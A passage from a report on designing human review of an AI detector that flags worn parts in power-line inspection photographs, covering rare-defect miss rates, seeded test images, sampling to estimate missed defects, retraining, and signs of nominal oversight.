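Justified persistence = cases where the person keeps their own correct answer / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

The paper calls these relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance. If the second falls, people are giving up correct judgements in favour of the AI's mistakes.

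In a made-up example, a reviewer and a detector disagree about 50 hooks. In 30 cases, the reviewer mistakes a shadow for wear and the detector correctly reports the hook as sound. In the other 20, the reviewer finds real wear that the detector missed. The table shows what might happen when the software adds explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer correctly switches to "sound" | 24 of 30 (80%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |
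| Reviewer correctly keeps "worn" | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct final decisions | 36 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Reviewer ends up agreeing with the detector | 32 of 50 (64%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Worn hooks recorded as sound | 8 | 12 |

The reviewer now agrees with the detector much more often and might well report trusting it more. The number of correct decisions hasn't changed, but the explanations have led the reviewer to raise four fewer false alarms, each of which might have sent a crew on a wasted trip, and to miss four more worn hooks, which stay on the line.

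## Running the review and auditing what it misses

Reviewers spend most of the day looking at sound equipment, and people search less well when defects are rare. A good review procedure has to allow for this. Missed defects don't appear in the records, so the procedure also has to measure how many get past the detector and the reviewer.

### Why people miss rare defects

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, later studies have found it with things such as road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

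The best evidence from professionals at work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, Evans and her colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, raising the prevalence of cancer there from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed only 12%. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in their normal work, when they thought the patients were real.

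*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but on average they were no worse at telling targets from everything else. A reviewer with this bias might notice the groove in a hook but want stronger evidence before reporting it. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so experience with power lines probably doesn't protect a reviewer from the bias. The average effect may be exaggerated, though, because the smaller studies tended to report the biggest shifts.

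The rarity of each type of defect matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who reliably reports a common defect such as rust could therefore miss most instances of a much rarer one, such as badly worn hooks.

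*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Rarity may likewise raise the miss rate less for missing caps, which are easier to spot, than for shallow grooves.

In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the detector flags 585, including 90 of the 100 defects. Defects therefore appear in about 15% of the flagged images but only 0.1% of the other 9,415. People miss the largest share of defects when defects are rare, as they are for anyone checking a long run of unflagged images for the detector's misses.

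### Whether the reviewer or the AI goes first

The software can show its marks as soon as the photograph opens, or wait until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested both arrangements on 20 students, who each searched 1,000 mammograms in each arrangement. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20% and were absent for the other 20%.

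When the students searched first and always saw the boxes afterwards, they missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. The improvement was greatest when the box was in the wrong place. This fits the eye-tracking results from the chocolate experiments. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* also warns that conspicuous marks can make people stop searching too soon.

Making the marks optional worked less well. In a separate experiment, Kunar let students decide after their first answer whether to see the boxes, and they chose to see them only 34% of the time. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). So the software should always show its marks after the first judgement.

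Evidence from specialists is more mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's reading of an X-ray with those who saw the AI's reading first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, but took no longer over the task.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), radiologists each judged 75 prostate scans, saw the AI's predictions and then finalised their answers. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they kept too many of their own wrong answers. In a second round, the researchers told them how well they had done and showed them the AI's answers from the start. The radiologists followed the AI more, but their results did not improve significantly.

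Judging first therefore protects reviewers from some of the AI's errors, but it can also make them reject some of its correct findings. A utility can limit these mistaken rejections by having a second reviewer check any high-scoring flag the first one rejects. If the second reviewer checked every rejected flag, the 495 false alarms in the example would alone take over eight hours at a minute each.

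Some evidence also suggests that people search less carefully when they know a model will check after them. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image on their first pass when they expected such help. Some people may hardly look at all. Kunar excluded one student who gave 82.5% of their answers in the optional condition in under a fifth of a second. On balance, the evidence favours judging first, but only if the utility checks that reviewers actually examine the image before they make that judgement.

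### A procedure for the working day

The example assumes that the utility can't have people read all 10,000 images, which would take about 167 hours at a minute each. Reviewers instead read the 585 flagged images, 300 unflagged ones chosen at random and 20 old photographs of known defects, all in one shuffled queue. Reading these 905 images takes about 15 hours.

The queue mixes flagged and unflagged images because a reviewer who saw only flagged ones would know before looking that the detector had found something in each, so the first judgement would not be independent. Unflagged images would also be harder to read well on their own, because only 0.1% of them show a defect, compared with about 12% of the images in the mixed queue. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on inspection images, but it follows from the research on prevalence.

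For each image, the reviewer goes through the following steps:

1. Open the plain photograph, with no marks or score, and record "defect", "no defect" or "cannot tell".
2. Look at the detector's output, which appears automatically, and compare it with the first judgement.
3. Check the other components in the picture, whether or not the marked one is damaged.
4. Switch the highlight off and grade any damage on the plain photograph.
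5. Record the final decision and, if it rejects a flag, the reason.

The table gives rough estimates of the time needed beyond one minute per flagged image. They assume three seconds to record each first judgement, ten seconds for a further look at each flagged image and five seconds for each reason.

| Part of the procedure | Extra time in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 300 unflagged images | 5 hours | Standard sampling arithmetic; mixing them into the queue rests on reasoning |
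| Adding 20 known defects | 20 minutes, plus preparation | Experiments with students, a hospital study and use at airports |
| Judging before seeing the AI's output | 45 minutes, possibly less | Experiments in medical imaging, with mixed results |
| Looking beyond the highlight | 1.6 hours | Indirect; the method suggested here rests on reasoning |
| Switching the highlight off | A few minutes | Reasoning, with indirect support from the chocolate experiments |
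| Giving a reason for each rejected flag | 40 minutes | Reasoning alone |

The whole procedure takes about 18 hours, so three reviewers could finish it in a day and still take breaks.

Looking beyond the highlight is the hardest step to enforce. Even experts often search incompletely. According to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, an estimated 24% to 36% of missed tumours in mammography are in areas the radiologist never searched. But in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, feedback based on where people had looked did not improve their search performance. Forcing people to wait before answering has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect either.

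Showing an image in sections may work better. This improved accuracy in the study of segmented images, although an earlier attempt to split displays in two did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. For a tower, the software could show an enlarged view of each insulator string and its fittings in turn, then ask for one answer per view. This gives the reviewer a more specific task than a general instruction to look carefully. However, it takes longer when a photograph has dozens of fittings, so a utility should try it on a small batch first.

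*Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes a simple screen design used to inspect ceramic parts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Operators see the raw image and the AI's overlay side by side, then confirm, override or label the finding. Showing both images keeps the overlay from hiding a crack, but leaves less room for each. A key that switches the overlay on and off lets the photograph fill the screen.

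Reviewers should also be able to redraw a box. Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections*, tested ways of measuring cracks in concrete with a headset that overlays digital labels on the real structure. More automation saved time but tended to reduce accuracy. Letting the inspector refine the automatic labels gave the best combination of results.

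Reviewers can choose their reason for rejecting a flag from a short menu. It should include at least "the marked part is sound", "the wrong part is marked, but another is defective" and "the photograph is too poor to judge". Without the second option, a correct flag with a misplaced highlight would be recorded as a false alarm. "Already tagged" is also useful for real defects that need no new repair order.

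Finally, reviewers need to know how the detector fails. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports laboratory experiments in which a strong warning about the system's errors made people rely less on wrong marks, while a milder one had no effect. Spending a few minutes looking at real misses and misplaced boxes would give reviewers such a warning.

### Measuring the reviewers with known defects

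A utility can mix photographs of known defects, called seeded defects, into the queue and count how many each reviewer misses. Airports in many countries similarly use software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of travellers' bags and tells screeners straight after a detection that the threat was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard need further training.

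In the hospital study, Evans and colleagues gave each inserted case a fictitious name and number with a matching history, and kept it out of the official records. They told a radiologist that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. A utility would need the same safeguards, because a seeded photograph of a badly worn hook could otherwise send a crew up an undamaged tower that day.

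Seeded defects can also improve the search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding known targets to the sequence raised the students' detection rate for the other targets from 69% to 74%, and false alarms remained very rare.

The benefit was limited to the type of target seeded. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers seeded only one letter, the students became no better at finding the other. A utility that seeds only broken insulator shells shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting worn hooks. It should seed every serious type of defect, especially the rare ones, even though it has the fewest photographs of those.

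*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with realistic consequences for workload. It compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image plus a large number of seeded ones, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. In a test with imitation tumours, readers with seeded images found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they seemed no better at telling targets from non-targets. In a test with letters, readers with seeded images took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds for those without.

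An audit needs far fewer seeded images than this. Twenty in a queue of 905 should slow reviewers much less, but will probably also improve their search less.

Reviewers should find out immediately when they miss a seeded defect. In the letter experiments, this feedback improved results overall and seemed to help most with rarely seeded targets. But feedback on every image may do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that studies with feedback after each image showed a stronger low-prevalence effect, presumably because people kept learning that there was nothing to find. A utility couldn't give feedback on every image anyway, since it doesn't know the right answer for most of them.

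The reliability of the miss rate on seeded defects depends on which photographs are selected, and defects from repair records are probably the easier ones to spot. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including older mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer. A utility can do the same with earlier photographs of parts that later failed or that a crew later found damaged.

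The selection should also include defects that the detector missed and some for which it highlighted the wrong part. Otherwise, the test will measure only how well the reviewer confirms the detector's correct findings.

The other weakness is the small sample size. A reviewer who misses three of 30 seeded defects has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With 20 seeded images a day split among three reviewers, collecting 30 results per person takes about a week. Daily results are therefore useful for feedback but a poor basis for judging anyone's performance.

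### Estimating what the detector missed

Unlike the seeded images, the 300 unflagged images in the queue provide an estimate of how many defects remain among the 9,415 images that the detector passed as sound.

Suppose the reviewers find no defects in the 300 images. The utility can then be 95% confident that the defect rate among unflagged images is at most about 1%, which is three divided by the sample size. At that rate, the 9,415 unflagged images would contain about 94 defects. The detector found 90, so it could have missed about half of all the defects.

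The detector actually missed only ten defects, but the utility doesn't know this. A random sample of 300 of the 9,415 images will contain none of the ten about 72% of the time. Finding none would also be the most likely result if the detector were somewhat worse.

To lower the limit to about 0.1%, or nine missed defects, reviewers would have to read around 3,000 images and find no defects, which would take 50 hours. They may not reach that limit, because a sample of that size would contain about three of the ten defects on average.

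| Unflagged images read | Defects found | Estimated defects among all 9,415 | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 50 hours |

A utility could spread a review of 3,000 images over ten batches, reading 300 from each and combining the results, as long as the detector, its threshold and the conditions stay much the same. The combined result is an average over the ten batches, so it could hide one bad batch from a new region. The images should also come from many different towers.

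The utility can sample most heavily from images that scored just below the threshold, where missed defects are probably most common, but it must include low-scoring images too. A worn hook under fresh paint may score 0.02, and an audit limited to scores near the threshold would miss it. Even with this uneven sampling, the utility can estimate the total number of missed defects if it samples at random within each range of scores and weights the results by the number of images in each range.

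All these limits hold only if the readers recognise every defect in the sample. If they miss 30%, as the radiologists did in the hospital study, the limit of 94 rises to about 134. If they find only 27%, as players of the luggage game did with its rarest items, it rises to almost 350. The utility can estimate the readers' miss rate from its seeded defects, ideally using images that look like the detector's typical misses.

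A second person should therefore read the sample without seeing the first person's answers. A field check is better still, since both readers may overlook a defect that is barely visible in the photograph. Sending crews to 300 random towers would be expensive, but crews who already climb towers for other work could photograph and assess an agreed list of parts while there. The utility could then compare their findings with the detector's scores. Because the towers they visit aren't a random sample, their findings are better for discovering what types of defect the detector misses than for estimating how many defects it misses.

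If the utility can have people review one whole batch before seeing the detector's results, it gets another estimate of how many defects the detector misses. Suppose the reviewers find 80 defects, and the detector flagged 72 of them. This suggests that the detector finds about 90% of defects. If it found 90 in total, there are probably about 100 in the batch. The calculation assumes that the reviewers and the detector make unrelated errors. If both tend to overlook the same worn hooks, the detector will look better than it is.

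When a part fails or a crew finds damage, reviewers can also check earlier photographs to see whether the defect was already visible and how the detector scored it. Breast screening programmes regularly do the same with earlier mammograms. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, studies have found visible signs on earlier images in up to 50% of cases, although some of these signs were minor and looked harmless.

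Hindsight makes such signs look more obvious than they were. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the miss rate range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person re-reading the old image knows about the later cancer. The utility should therefore put the old photograph into an ordinary review queue and see whether a reviewer who doesn't know its history reports the defect.

### Using corrections to retrain the model

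The reviewers' decisions can become training data. In the example, one batch produces 90 confirmed defects and 495 corrected false alarms. Retraining on these should help the detector distinguish a groove from a shadow.

But the ten defects the model missed are not among the 585 images, so it can't learn from them. If the utility adds the unflagged images to the training data and labels them all as sound, it trains the model to classify those ten defects as sound parts.

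The usual measure of progress, the share of flags that are correct, can hide this. Suppose the retrained detector flags only 300 images in a similar batch, and 80 of them show real defects. The share has risen from 15% to 27%, and the reviewers are pleased to have fewer false alarms, but the detector now misses 20 defects instead of 10.

To correct this, the utility has to add defects from other sources, including the random sample, crews and reviewers who notice something the detector didn't mark. EPRI notes that the Newfoundland Power pilot had some trouble matching its results to the right poles on the map. A correction attached to the wrong pole could send a crew to the wrong place, so someone should check the location as well as the label.

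The utility also needs to keep some images out of training. If it trains the detector on its seeded defects, it can no longer use them to test how the detector handles defects it hasn't seen. After each retraining, it should test the new version on towers kept out of training, set the threshold again and compare misses by type of defect before using the new version.

Labelling takes time, so it helps to choose the most useful images. Active learning methods do this, often by selecting the images the model is least certain about. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes their use in STAR, an EU-funded project that worked with photographs of shavers and toothbrush parts from Philips and car air vents from the Portuguese manufacturer Iber-Oleff. In the proposed system, the model sorts clear cases into good and defective, and people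 judge the uncertain ones.

Active learning reduced the number of labelled images the models needed, though the size of the reduction depended on the product, the available images and the selection method. For power lines, it can miss the same errors as sampling near the threshold, because a model can misclassify a worn hook with high confidence. A utility could choose most of its images by active learning and a fixed share at random, since only the random share can support an estimate of the detector's miss rate.

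### Monitoring fatigue

In the STAR project, people also labelled images less accurately as time went on, which Rožanec and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Boredom might produce the same pattern. Either way, a utility should check whether its reviewers miss more seeded defects late in a session, and schedule breaks accordingly.

The researchers could predict the accuracy of a person's later labels only by using images whose correct labels they knew. They propose using artificial images, which are easier to obtain than photographs of real worn hooks, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. The researchers also envisage a model that monitors inspectors for signs of fatigue, and say that predicting fatigue without known answers needs more research. For now, a utility would do better to rely on seeded defects and sensible working hours than to buy software marketed as detecting fatigue.

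### Signs that oversight has become nominal

Oversight is nominal when a person still approves each decision but no longer checks it. The software's logs can show signs of this, but most of those signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What else could cause it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly every flag | A high threshold, or a line with a known bad part, so that most flags really are correct | Compare with what repair crews find |
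| Reviewers reject nearly every flag | Very few defects, or a new camera or season that has raised false alarms | Have a second person read a sample of the rejected flags |
| Very short viewing times | Easy images, an experienced reviewer or a fault in the timing log | Compare seeded results for quick and slow decisions |
| Missed seeded defects | Subtle or blurred examples, unfamiliar equipment, a wrong answer key or chance | Give the same images to other reviewers |
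| First judgements almost always say "no defect", then change to match the AI | A detector that finds defects people can't easily see | Check the first judgements on seeded defects |
| Reviewers never add a defect that the detector missed | A detector with few misses, or a screen that makes adding boxes tedious | Look at the random sample and try the screen |
| The same reason for every rejected flag | One recurring error, such as shadows, or a menu without the right option | Re-read some of the rejected images |

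The acceptance rate means little without an expected rate to compare it with. In the example, only 15% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who accepted all of them would order work on 495 sound parts, and crews would soon complain. A reviewer who rejected all of them would be right 85% of the time and cause no immediate trouble, but would dismiss all 90 defects the detector found. When defects are rare, careless rejection is more dangerous than careless acceptance and harder to notice.

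Speed is also an ambiguous sign of how carefully someone reviewed an image. The Siemens workers judged circuit boards very accurately in about five seconds each, but five seconds is not enough to search a photograph of a whole tower. A utility should set expected review times for each type of image, and first check decisions made too quickly for anyone to have seen the picture. A minimum viewing time would make the log look better, but the reviewer could spend the extra seconds looking at something else.

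Missed seeded defects are the most direct evidence, because the utility knows the right answer. If one reviewer misses many more than colleagues do on the same images, the cause may be fatigue or a gap in training. If everyone starts missing them, the more likely causes are the length of the queue, the screen or the images, and retraining one person won't help. Reprimanding reviewers for every miss will encourage them to report anything doubtful, which improves their scores but sends more crews to undamaged towers.
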